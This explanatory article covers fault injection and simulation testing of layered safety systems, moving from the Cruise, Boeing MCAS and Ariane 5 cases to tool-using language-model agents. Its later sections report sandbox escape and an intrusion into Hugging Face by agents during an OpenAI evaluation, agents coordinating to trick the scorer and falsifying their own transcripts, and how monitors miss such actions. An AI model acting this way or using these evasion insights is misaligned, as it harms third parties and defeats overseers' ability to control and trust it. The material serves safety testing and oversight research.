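A handoff log in the shuttle's format might have recorded this as "side impact detected, pull-over started, wheel slip detected, vehicle stopped". Each entry would have matched what the system decided or measured, but the log would not have shown that a person was involved. The wheels slipped because her body was holding the taxi back. The slip ended a manoeuvre that might otherwise have continued for up to 30 m, but the system treated the slip as a problem with the vehicle's motion.

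A camera on the taxi's left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. An investigator would have needed these raw images to see what the taxi had done. From the decision log alone, they could have concluded that it had responded correctly to a minor collision.

California's current testing rules require a separate, read-only recorder that keeps sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must preserve the data for three years. The rules set no minimum for the time after the collision, so a recorder that met only the 30-second requirement could capture the approach and the impact but miss the entire pull-over.

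Complete data is also of little use to people who don't see it. The first clip the taxi sent to Cruise's remote assistance centre lasted three seconds and covered only the collision. Cruise later obtained a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and by the next morning more than 100 employees knew about it. In meetings that day, Cruise played or tried to play the video for officials but didn't mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise never got them back. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but Stanford CIS notes that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors.

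Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman's later paper, argues that the taxi could have avoided the dragging by waiting for remote confirmation before it moved. A log that recorded only whether a human had connected would not show the important fact that the taxi moved first.

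A fault injection campaign that relied on the vehicle's own log could also have missed the danger. If a tester had sent the taxi a false side-impact signal and counted each completed pull-over as a success, the taxi would have passed every run. To expose the problem, she would have had to simulate a person under the car, make the taxi misclassify the impact, and measure the person's distance from the wheels without relying on the vehicle's software.

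## What can simulation not show?

A tester could have simulated a person under the Cruise taxi only if her simulator allowed it and she had thought of it. Simulators omit many things, some of them important. The injected faults may also differ from real ones, and a result from one simulator may not hold in another or on a real vehicle. Even without these problems, a campaign measures only how the layers respond to failures, not how often failures occur.

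### The alarms missing from Boeing's tests

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. It acted when a sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. If MCAS acted when it shouldn't, the pilots were the fallback layer.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how Boeing assessed pilots' responses to stabiliser movement by MCAS. In an engineering simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the force on the control column. In line with Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise such a movement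 and counter it immediately. It rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that could activate MCAS. On the real aircraft, the false sensor reading also triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

Three 737 MAX crews faced similar sensor faults in 2018 and 2019, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. In October 2018, a Lion Air crew worked through three checklists and landed safely. On the aircraft's next flight, from Jakarta, a different crew had the same fault, with the left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. The system pushed the nose down more than 20 times in one six-minute stretch. The crew countered each push, but the last few only partly, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an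 Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently used the switches that cut off the automatic trim, but the aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. The flight data suggest that the switches were later back on. The system then pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

These findings were preliminary, and the NTSB notes that design, training and experience can all affect how pilots respond. But the test clearly had a gap, because Boeing injected the failure at the output. This method is quick and repeatable but omits any other effects of the underlying fault.

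The hospital shuttle's testers could make the same mistake with a safety driver. If they overwrite the planned path and time how fast he takes over, he faces one problem in a quiet cabin. In service, a failing power supply might cause the bad path and also blank his display and set off several alarms. For each output they overwrite, the testers should also inject at least one plausible cause further upstream and compare what the driver sees and hears in each case. The NTSB similarly recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume pilots will respond promptly.

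### The missing units in the Ariane 5 tests

Unlike Boeing's tests, which left out some effects of a fault, Ariane 5's system tests left out the components that contained the fault. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket's first flight to its two inertial units, which measured its orientation and movement. The units had identical hardware and software, and one ran as a backup while the other was active.

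About 30 seconds after Ariane 5 lifted off, a function that served no purpose in flight tried to store a number in a 16-bit format, which can hold nothing above 32,767. The number depended on horizontal speed, which Ariane 5 built up five times as fast as Ariane 4, which already used this software. The number was too large, so the backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then read a diagnostic message from the active unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

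The units had shut down as specified. Their designers had assumed that any such error would come from a random hardware fault, so the other unit would still work.

Before the launch, engineers had simulated many complete flights, including some with equipment failures and recovery. The simulations used many real components, but software models replaced both inertial units. The project had originally planned to connect the real units and feed them artificial sensor signals, but dropped the idea in 1992 for four reasons. It considered the units already qualified and doubted that the artificial signals would be precise enough. The units also worked in steps of 1 ms, while the simulation used steps of 6 ms. Finally, engineers could simulate failures only with a model.

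That last reason poses a problem for fault injection, because a model fails only in the ways its programmers provided for. A tester could have made one modelled unit fail, watched the other take over, and learned nothing about an error in the software of both real units. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the project's reasons as technically valid, but concluded that it would have been better to give up some accuracy and include the real units. Separate tests of the units had also missed the error, because their specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory.

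After the accident, investigators ran the units' software in a simulation with data from the actual flight and reproduced the failure. Simulation could therefore have found the error beforehand if it had combined the real software with the right trajectory. The board recommended a test facility with as much real equipment as possible, realistic inputs and complete simulated flights. For the shuttle, this means testing both with modelled computers, which testers can make fail in any way they choose, and with the real monitor and fallback computer running their released software, where fewer kinds of failure are possible.

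### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

A tester can imitate many hardware faults directly, for example by disconnecting a wire. Software faults are harder to imitate because they come from human mistakes, and ordinary testing removes the most obvious faults before release.

In 2000, Henrique Madeira and colleagues examined whether a common type of injection tool, which corrupts a running program's memory and registers, could imitate real software faults. They concluded that it could not reproduce about 44 per cent of software faults, mainly those involving a wrong algorithm or a flawed design. João Durães and Madeira later examined more than 600 faults that programmers had corrected in open-source software. Nearly two thirds were omissions, such as a missing check or a missing function call. They used the most common types of fault to design a tool that makes equivalent changes to a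 compiled program.

Injecting realistic types of mistake does not ensure that the faults resemble those left in released software. Roberto Natella, Madeira and colleagues showed this in 2013 with more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems. The systems' ordinary tests consistently exposed up to 72 per cent of the injected faults, and faults that easy to find would rarely survive until release. Those that do survive tend to have an effect only under unusual conditions, so a monitor is also more likely to miss them.

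Suppose the shuttle's testers inject 1,000 software faults, each of which makes the primary layer fail, and 720 of them are conspicuous enough that the developer's ordinary tests would catch them. The monitor catches all 720, perhaps because they crash the driving computer at once, but only half of the other 280. Measured coverage is then 86 per cent, but coverage of the faults that could plausibly reach passengers is 50 per cent. To avoid inflating the figure, the testers can first run each faulty version through those ordinary tests and discard the versions that fail.

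These field studies examined conventional programs. A learned object recogniser can miss a van without any mistake in its code, so its testers need a different source of realistic faults. They could, for example, replay errors the recogniser has made on recorded drives. The timing of the errors matters as well as their number. A recogniser that misses a white van in one frame will probably miss it in the next twenty, because the van and the light have hardly changed. A tester who deletes the van from the same number of randomly chosen single frames might barely affect the shuttle.

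For the rest of the driving software, published faults are a useful starting point. In 2020, Joshua Garcia and colleagues classified 499 bugs from the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware by cause, symptom and affected component. A campaign based on such a list still uses faults from other vehicles' software, but it is probably closer to the shuttle's real faults than a list its testers invented.

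### Two simulators, two verdicts

Testers often run most tests in a simple, fast simulator and the rest in a detailed, slow one. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, ran 592 scenarios in both kinds to check how often the two agree. They used two driving systems, Autoware Mini and a motion planner called FrenetiX. For Autoware Mini, the simple simulator supplied the exact positions of obstacles, while in the detailed one the software had to find them in simulated lidar data. The researchers injected no faults, but fault injection campaigns depend on the same kinds of simulator.

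The simulators agreed on whether the car had failed in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 per cent for FrenetiX. These figures make the simple simulators look more reliable than they are, because in most of the scenarios where the simulators agreed, neither reported a failure. Both reported a failure in only 1.7 per cent of all scenarios, which is less than a tenth of the scenarios in which at least one did.

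The researchers then ran a genetic search for failures in each type of simulator and counted only the failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. They also tried a combined search, which used the simple simulator for a scenario only if a trained classifier predicted that the two simulators would agree. The table gives averages for six searches, with the same time allowed for each method.

| Search method | Pedestrian crosses | Car cuts in | Lane change on a motorway |
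|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 17 failures in 663 tests | 0 in 613 | 6 in 273 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 in 360 | 129 in 320 | 16 in 70 |
| Combined | 247 in 410 | 177 in 305 | 44 in 118 |

In the cut-in scenario, six searches totaling about 3,700 tests in the simple simulator found no confirmed failures, although failures were common. A tester with only that simulator would have had a precise but badly wrong result.

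The combined search found the most failures but is less suitable for showing that a system is safe. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator and repeated them in the detailed one, where 20 per cent of the pedestrian tests and 16 per cent of the motorway tests failed. Counting such passes as successful takeovers in a fault injection campaign would overestimate coverage. The tester should repeat a random sample of passes in the detailed simulator and use the results to correct the estimate.

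Detailed simulators can also give different results for the same test. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three learned lane-keeping systems in three simulators. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two. On average, 47 per cent of the failures found with a single simulator occurred in all three.

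Searching with two simulators at once, and favouring roads on which both gave similar results, raised this to 70 per cent. The best pair reached 98 and 99 per cent for two of the lane-keeping systems but only 25 per cent for the third, so a pair that works well for one system may be a poor choice for another.

Agreement between simulators is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the three use the same game engine and the same simplified type of physics. They could therefore share an error, as the layers of a system can. A failure that appears in only one simulator may still be real if no other simulator models its cause. The tester should investigate it before discarding it.

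### Same test, different result

A simulated test can pass on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. Programmers call such a test flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel among the causes in simulators. The system under test can also be a cause. One of the paper's examples is a lift controller that uses randomness to assign lifts, so it can behave differently from run to run even in a perfectly repeatable simulation.

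Variation between runs matters more when the vehicle is close to failing. In a preliminary check for the lane-keeping study, Sorokin and colleagues drove each system ten times on each of 16 roads. The car's distance from the centre of its lane varied by less than 0.7 m between runs, and it never failed. But the study counted a distance above 2.2 m as a failure, so the same variation could decide whether the car passed or failed on a road where it normally strayed 2 m from the centre.

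Flakiness makes comparison with a fault-free run less reliable. Suppose the shuttle's simulator produces a collision in 5 per cent of runs for reasons unrelated to any fault. A tester injects 1,000 harmless faults, one per run, and compares each run with its own fault-free run. In about 48 of these pairs, only the run with the injected fault will end in a collision, and she will wrongly blame the fault.

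She can avoid most of these errors by repeating both runs, perhaps twenty times each, and comparing how often they end in a collision. Since this takes twenty times as many runs, it makes sense only for the faults that look harmful, plus a random sample of those that look harmless. The sample is necessary because a takeover that fails one time in ten will pass a single test 90 per cent of the time.

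### From the simulator to a real vehicle

Few experiments repeat simulated runs on a physical vehicle. To test sensor faults, Tian and colleagues chose ten simulated violations for each of five fault types, repeated the selection five times, and recreated the cases on a car running Apollo. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned or moved the lidar, and shone a powerful torch at the sensors. They used cardboard boxes to represent other road users.

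| Fault | Violations that recurred on the real car |
|---|---|
| Lens partly covered | 60% |
| Particles on the lens | 62% |
| Lidar moved | 80% |
| Lidar turned | 82% |
| Strong light on camera and lidar | 92% |

The researchers describe the effects as reliable and deterministic in the real world. That description fits the strong light better than the covered lens, for which four in ten violations did not recur. Even so, most of the simulated problems were real rather than artefacts of the simulator.

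The experiment cannot show how often a simulated pass is wrong, because the researchers repeated only the simulated violations. For a safety claim, a wrong pass matters more than a wrong violation. The robot that Jäger and colleagues built illustrates the risk. A 50 ms look-ahead kept it within its limit in the simpler of two simulators but was far too short for the physical robot.

The shuttle's testers should therefore repeat passes as well as failures on a test track. They could choose the passes with the smallest safety margins, whose results are the most likely to change, and add some at random. If 30 randomly chosen passes all pass again on the track, the share of false passes could still be nearly 10 per cent. That upper limit may be too high for a safety claim, but it is better than having no estimate.

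Some runs are too dangerous to repeat physically, even with cardboard boxes in place of real obstacles. Hardware-in-the-loop tests can cover part of the gap between simulation and physical testing, but they still cannot reproduce the effects of mud on a real lidar.

### A billion hours

Even with a perfect simulator and realistic faults, a fault injection campaign would give an accurate estimate of coverage but not of the accident rate. The accident rate also depends on how often the primary layer fails, which the campaign cannot measure because the tester decides how many failures to inject.

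Measuring the accident rate directly is hardly practical. In a 2016 paper, Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner imagined a fleet of a million vehicles, each driven for an hour a day. For the fleet to have no more than one catastrophic computer failure in 1,000 days, the vehicles must average a billion hours of driving between such failures. Confirming that rate would take at least a billion hours of test driving, and in practice several times that for statistical confidence.

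Even with no failures, 95 per cent confidence requires about three billion hours of driving. A thousand test vehicles driving day and night would need about 340 years. Ten thousand computers, each simulating traffic at ten times normal speed, could cover those hours in under three and a half years, but the result would apply only to the simulated traffic. A change to the software could also mean starting again.

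Koopman and Wagner concluded that developers should not rely on this kind of testing alone. They recommended introducing vehicles in restricted conditions first, checking the complex layer with a simpler one, and injecting faults. A layered design appears to need far less testing. If the shuttle's primary layer fails once in 10,000 hours, the backup can miss one in 100,000 of those failures and the shuttle will still meet the target of one failure in a billion hours. About 300,000 injected failures without a miss would support that figure for the backup, and a hundred simulators could run them in ten or eleven days.

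The calculation breaks down if the campaign leaves out even a small share of the real failures. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which the primary layer fails and $u$ the share of its failures that belong to types the testers never injected. If the backup misses all of those, uncaught failures occur at a rate of at least

$$\lambda u.$$

With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ per hour and $u = 0.001$, the rate is one per ten million hours, a hundred times the target. More runs with the known types would not reduce it. To support the billion-hour target, the testers would have to know that their list covers all but one in 100,000 of the real failures, which simulation cannot show.

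Automated search can explore only the variables and events that people have built into the simulation. A genetic search can find an unexpected combination of rain, speed and lidar angle if someone has included those variables. It would not have generated a scenario with a person under the Cruise taxi unless the simulator's designers had made that possible.

### Is the simulator good enough for this purpose?

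Regulators have begun to ask for evidence about the simulator itself. The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, allow manufacturers to use simulation results if they can show that the simulation tools are credible. The UN's guidelines on new assessment and test methods for automated driving take the same approach. Both consider five properties:

- **Capability:** what the tools can model, and the risks of relying on them
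- **Accuracy:** how closely their results match real measurements
- **Correctness:** whether the data and algorithms are sound
- **Usability:** what training the users need and how well the organisation manages the tools
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether the tools suit this vehicle and the conditions in which it will operate

A simulator might reproduce the shuttle's ordinary journeys almost perfectly but still be wrong about failures, for example by modelling the fallback computer as taking control instantly. The manufacturer should inject the same failures on a track and in the simulator, then compare the detection time, the switching time and the stopping position.

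How accurate the simulator must be depends on the conclusion. In the main-road example, the shuttle stops about 8 m short of the obstacle after a silent failure, so a 3 m error in the simulated stopping distance would not change the result. For an erratic failure with the quicker, four-reading check, the margin is about 2 m, so the same error could hide a collision.

A credibility assessment would probably have raised the right question about the Ariane tests, because someone would have had to justify using modelled inertial units. But such an assessment covers the simulation tools, not the choice of scenarios. A simulator can match every measurement from the track and still omit a case the tester didn't think of, such as an ambulance reversing.

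The UN guidelines therefore treat simulation as one of several sources of evidence. The others include track and public road tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes, and monitoring of vehicles in service.

### Counting surprises in service

Monitoring in service is the only one of these methods that keeps collecting failures nobody thought of. It can also show how far the testers' list falls short. The statisticians Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a simple estimate for problems of this kind. If a sample contains $N$ failures, and $N_1$ of them belong to types that have occurred only once, then the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is roughly

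$$\frac{N_1}{N}.$$

Suppose the hospital records 50 primary-layer failures in the first year, and five of them are each the only one of their type. About one in ten future failures will then be of a type that has not yet occurred in service. The campaign may already include some of those types, so the hospital should also count how many of the 50 failures were of types the testers never injected. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so a software update or a first winter can make it too optimistic. It also depends on how finely the engineers divide failures into types.

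Each surprise should become a new test, along with variations on it. Learning this way is slow and uncomfortable, since passengers are on board when the failure happens. It is more acceptable for a 20 km/h shuttle with a staff member on board than for a thousand driverless cars on motorways, which is the reason for introducing vehicles in restricted conditions first. False takeovers and handoffs with little time to spare are also worth recording, because they are much more common than accidents and can reveal the same weaknesses.

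### Stating what simulation is for

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires one. The developer has to state each claim, explain why the evidence supports it, and deal with a long list of hazards and pitfalls, but the standard doesn't prescribe a fixed set of tests.

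Part of the shuttle's safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Contribution of simulation | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects a path through an obstacle in time | Detection times from thousands of injected failures | Passed and failed runs repeated on a track |
| The fallback layer can brake the shuttle | Very little, because every simulated cable is connected | A brake test before each day's service |
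| The primary layer fails less than once in 10,000 hours | Some early warning of weaknesses | Hours driven with the current software |
| The injected failures cover the real ones | None | New types of failure counted in service |

Setting out the argument this way makes it harder to substitute a large number of simulated runs for evidence that simulation can't provide. Under UL 4600, developers should also track safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim still holds. For the first claim, the indicator might be the share of handoffs in service that take longer than the slowest one in simulation. If that share exceeds its threshold, the hospital has to revise the claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

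Safety cases have a poor record when the people writing them assume the system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors, and that its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Nancy Leveson has argued that writing a case for safety encourages people to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest.

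The shuttle's developers could reduce this risk by giving the case to engineers whose job is to disprove it. Those engineers might start with the second row of the table by unplugging the brake cable on a real shuttle and checking whether the morning brake test detects the fault.

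## Does the method work for agents built on language models?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and an agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a database or a command line. Suppose the hospital also has an agent that reads appointment emails, looks up the shuttle timetable, books seats and texts the patients. Nobody knows how to verify a language model, so the agent's owners surround the model with other layers, as the shuttle's designers did with the driving computer.

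Fault injection works well on the tools and messages that an agent depends on. It is harder to apply to the model itself, because the model can change its behaviour in response to the layers around it.

### The layers around a booking agent

| Layer | What it does | How a tester could disable it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Makes the model likely to keep to its task and refuse harmful requests | Overwrite the action the model chose with a harmful one |
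| Filters on input and output | Block an email with hidden instructions, or a text that reveals a diagnosis | Switch them off, or make them approve everything |
| Permission checks | Let the agent book seats but not open medical records | Grant the extra permission on a copy of the database |
| Isolated environment, or sandbox | Keeps the agent's commands away from the hospital's network | Open a route to an imitation of that network |
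| Monitoring | Scans the agent's actions and alerts staff | Drop or delay the alerts |
| Human approval | A receptionist confirms each cancellation | Simulate one who confirms everything |

The model is the primary layer, and few of the other layers could do its work. Instead, they block an action, pause the agent or hand the task to a person. Stopping is usually safer for software than for a car on a motorway, but not always. For example, if a filter stops the agent after it has cancelled a patient's old seat but before it has booked the new one, the patient has no ride.

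Like a driving computer, a filter can stop responding or keep running but give wrong results. If the filter's server crashes, the tester needs to know whether the agent waits or continues unfiltered. If the filter keeps running but approves everything, the system appears to be working normally.

Agent tests also need a run with every layer off. A shuttle whose planned path goes through a van will hit the van unless another layer acts. An agent may never attempt the harmful action, and the same request can produce different actions each time. If the tester removes the permission check and no medical record leaks, the other layers may have worked or may have had nothing to do. Invented figures show how the baseline separates these cases:

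| Layers in place | Leaks in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| None, on an imitation of the hospital's network | 40 |
| All except the permission check | 4 |
| All | 0 |

Without the permission check, the other layers prevented about 36 of the 40 leaks, a coverage of 90 per cent. If the agent leaked a record only twice in 1,000 runs on average, about one in seven sets of 1,000 runs would show no leaks even if the layers did nothing. The baseline still includes the model's training, so it measures how the trained model behaves on its own. It is also the most dangerous run in the campaign, because the imitation network has to contain whatever the agent does.

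### Broken tools and garbled messages

Engineers at Netflix popularised chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately causing failures in a live service to check that it keeps working. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the idea to tool-using agents, with adjustable sets of faults that imitate those of real services. Of the six earlier agent benchmarks it compares, only one injected faults, and only partly.

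For the booking agent, a tester might choose these faults:

- **Tool error:** the timetable lookup returns "not found".
- **Delay:** a booking is confirmed so late that the agent has already booked a second seat.
- **Wrong content:** the timetable gives 14:10 instead of 14:40.
- **Corrupted message:** one agent asks for Tuesday and another receives "Thursday".
- **Lost context:** the text the model works from no longer includes the email about the patient's wheelchair.

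An error message is easy to notice. The last three faults are harder, because the agent receives well-formed, plausible text.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that injects faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. For example, it can delay a message from a planning agent to a coding agent. It also marks the affected step in the run's record, so the tester knows where the fault began. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) focuses on messages and uses matched runs to study questions such as whether a fault does more damage at some stages of a task than at others.

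*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) concludes that using a larger model does not make an agent more tolerant of faults. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to tools. The experiment injected wrong content, bad timing and replies in the wrong format. Its mix of faults came from public material on the code-sharing site GitHub, where people report some problems more readily than others. The paper therefore describes the mix as a stress test and warns against using it for certification.

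An agent's failure to recover can also be hard to interpret. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that runs with the same fault and outcome can differ in what the agent had a chance to find out. Suppose the timetable tool gives the wrong time and the patient misses her shuttle. In one run, the agent later opened the correct timetable and ignored the difference. In another, it saw the correct timetable only after texting her, and in a third it never saw it. Only the first run shows that the agent overlooked evidence it could have acted on. A tester who scores all three as failed recoveries will wrongly blame the model for the other two, in which it didn't have the correct time when it texted her.

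### Teams with a faulty member

When several agents divide a task, one agent's mistakes can reach the others. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested six multi-agent systems on four kinds of task. They introduced mistakes into an agent's responses with two automated methods and compared three team structures: a chain in which each agent passes work to the next, a group in which neighbouring agents talk in both directions, and a hierarchy in which one agent directs two others that also talk to each other.

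Performance fell least in the hierarchy, by 5.5 per cent, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 per cent in the other two structures. One plausible reason is that the two lower agents can correct each other while the agent above them keeps the original instructions.

The researchers also tried two protections. One let each agent challenge the others' output, and the other added an inspector, an extra agent that reviewed and corrected messages. These recovered up to 96.4 per cent of the faulty agents' errors. This was the best result, so it can't serve as an estimate of coverage, and injected mistakes may be easier to spot than those a model makes by itself. The models are also two years old, though the comparison of structures will probably stay valid longer than the percentages.

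### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, isolation failed while OpenAI was running something close to a baseline test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the test, an evaluation called ExploitGym that measures whether a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual protections to measure the models' full ability. Agents got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents were running an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few were running GPT-5.6 Sol.

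| Layer | State during the incident |
|---|---|
| Training | In place, but it had sometimes rewarded models for going outside their task |
| Filters for dangerous cyber activity | Off on purpose |
| Instructions and automatic review used in OpenAI's products | Not in use |
| Isolated environment | In place, and failed |
| Monitoring | In place for networks and accounts, but monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research |
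| Human response | Available, but the first alert did not lead to a stop |

OpenAI's monitoring raised three main alerts (times are in UTC):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | First alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call responders advise that it need not stop. |
| 5 July | Second alert, after an internal server fails. Staff find that agents had gained administrator control of it and take it offline. |
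| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume after repairs. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's systems. |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Third alert, about activity on OpenAI's own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the evaluation. |
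| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |

The third alert came more than eight days after the agents first obtained Hugging Face's data. Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. By then the intrusion had been over for six days and Hugging Face had already announced it. This detection would count as a miss under a coverage measure with a deadline.

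When the earlier alert came in June, the monitoring worked, but no handoff to people followed. After the July alert, people did take control and repair the server, but they restarted the evaluation with a weakness that nobody had found. This is the same danger as returning control to a driving computer that is still broken. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

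### Switching the layers back on

After the incident, OpenAI measured how much the missing layers would have helped. Preliminary tests suggested that adding the instructions and surrounding software from its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Those tests changed the instructions and the software together, so they don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, on recorded runs from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

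The company later replayed the incident through an expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This escape was probably one on the night of 9 July, since the agents had first reached the internet about three days before the breach.

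A replay can show only whether the system would have raised an alert. Staff might not have acted on it, since in June they had an alert and let the evaluation continue. In September, when a model in training reached the live internet, the new system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This real event is better evidence than a replay of whether people act on alerts, though it is only one case.

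All these results come from OpenAI. The outside investigators did not assess the safeguards, which their agreement with the company excluded.

### Reconstructing the incident from the logs

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety organisation Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an improvised message board through which the supposedly isolated agents had communicated.

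Matching the messages with the transcripts showed that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. It also showed which agents had assigned work to which others. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed the action times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To look for missing transcripts, they tried to find the action that had produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They concluded that their transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. But many transcripts had gaps, partly because resetting an agent's environment could erase recent entries, so the transcripts captured only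 a little over 90 per cent of that activity.

Some of the surviving entries were false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent had made the record differ from what it really did. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Checking the messages against the transcripts helped to find missing entries, but finding false ones would require a record that the agents could neither write to nor influence.

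### A failing part that adapts

An agent built on a language model can look for gaps in a monitor's coverage, unlike a physical fault such as mud on a lidar. The agents in the incident expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating, and at least a fifth of them showed clear interest in tampering with the record. OpenAI had not switched on such a check, so expecting the layer was enough to change what the agents did.

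This undermines a calculation that works for vehicles. Suppose the booking agent's filter misses 1 per cent of harmful messages. If an agent keeps trying, and each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

An agent that learns from each refusal could do even better, and if it shares its findings, the next agent can start from them. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there were among the 22 per cent that no model had ever solved. A campaign that injects one prepared harmful action per run would miss this effect, so the tester also needs long runs in which the task is impossible and the agent can react to being blocked.

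### When the monitor resembles the agent

A language model can read transcripts much faster than a person, so developers often use one model to monitor another. If both were trained on similar data, they may overlook the same things, which would make their similar training a common cause of failure.

Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. They didn't catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

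They did not compare it with an unrelated model, so the leniency may be common to all current models rather than a result of shared training. A tester could check this by planting known misconduct in a few hundred transcripts and giving them to several monitors, some related to the agent and some not. The useful figure is how often the agent's failures and the monitor's misses coincide, as with the 27 programs in the Knight and Leveson experiment.

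### When the model recognises the test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested, because it reads all of its input and an imitation hospital with three patients and an empty calendar may not look real. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, a test that finds no failures is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use at the hospital. The shuttle's brakes don't have this problem because they work the same way on a test track as on the campus.

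Fault injection can itself give the model clues that it is being tested. The MCP experiment labels its injected replies with a header to prevent misuse. Such labels help the tester, but they have to stay out of the text that the model sees. Replaying real bookings with one altered detail would give the model fewer clues than an invented scenario.

A model can pass its tests and fail in use even if it does not recognise the tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that its earlier evaluations had missed. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It explains that persistent models have more opportunities to do something unwanted, so short tests may end too soon to reveal this.

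### OpenAI's safety-case proposal

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally amount to a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

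The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposal's three pillars:

| Pillar | Examples of what it recommends |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Avoid rewarding models for cheating, and track whether they recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress |
| Containment | Have models from the training run attack the sandboxes and every service they could reach, then close the gaps |
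| Monitoring | Detect harmful actions live, alert a person and pause the run automatically |

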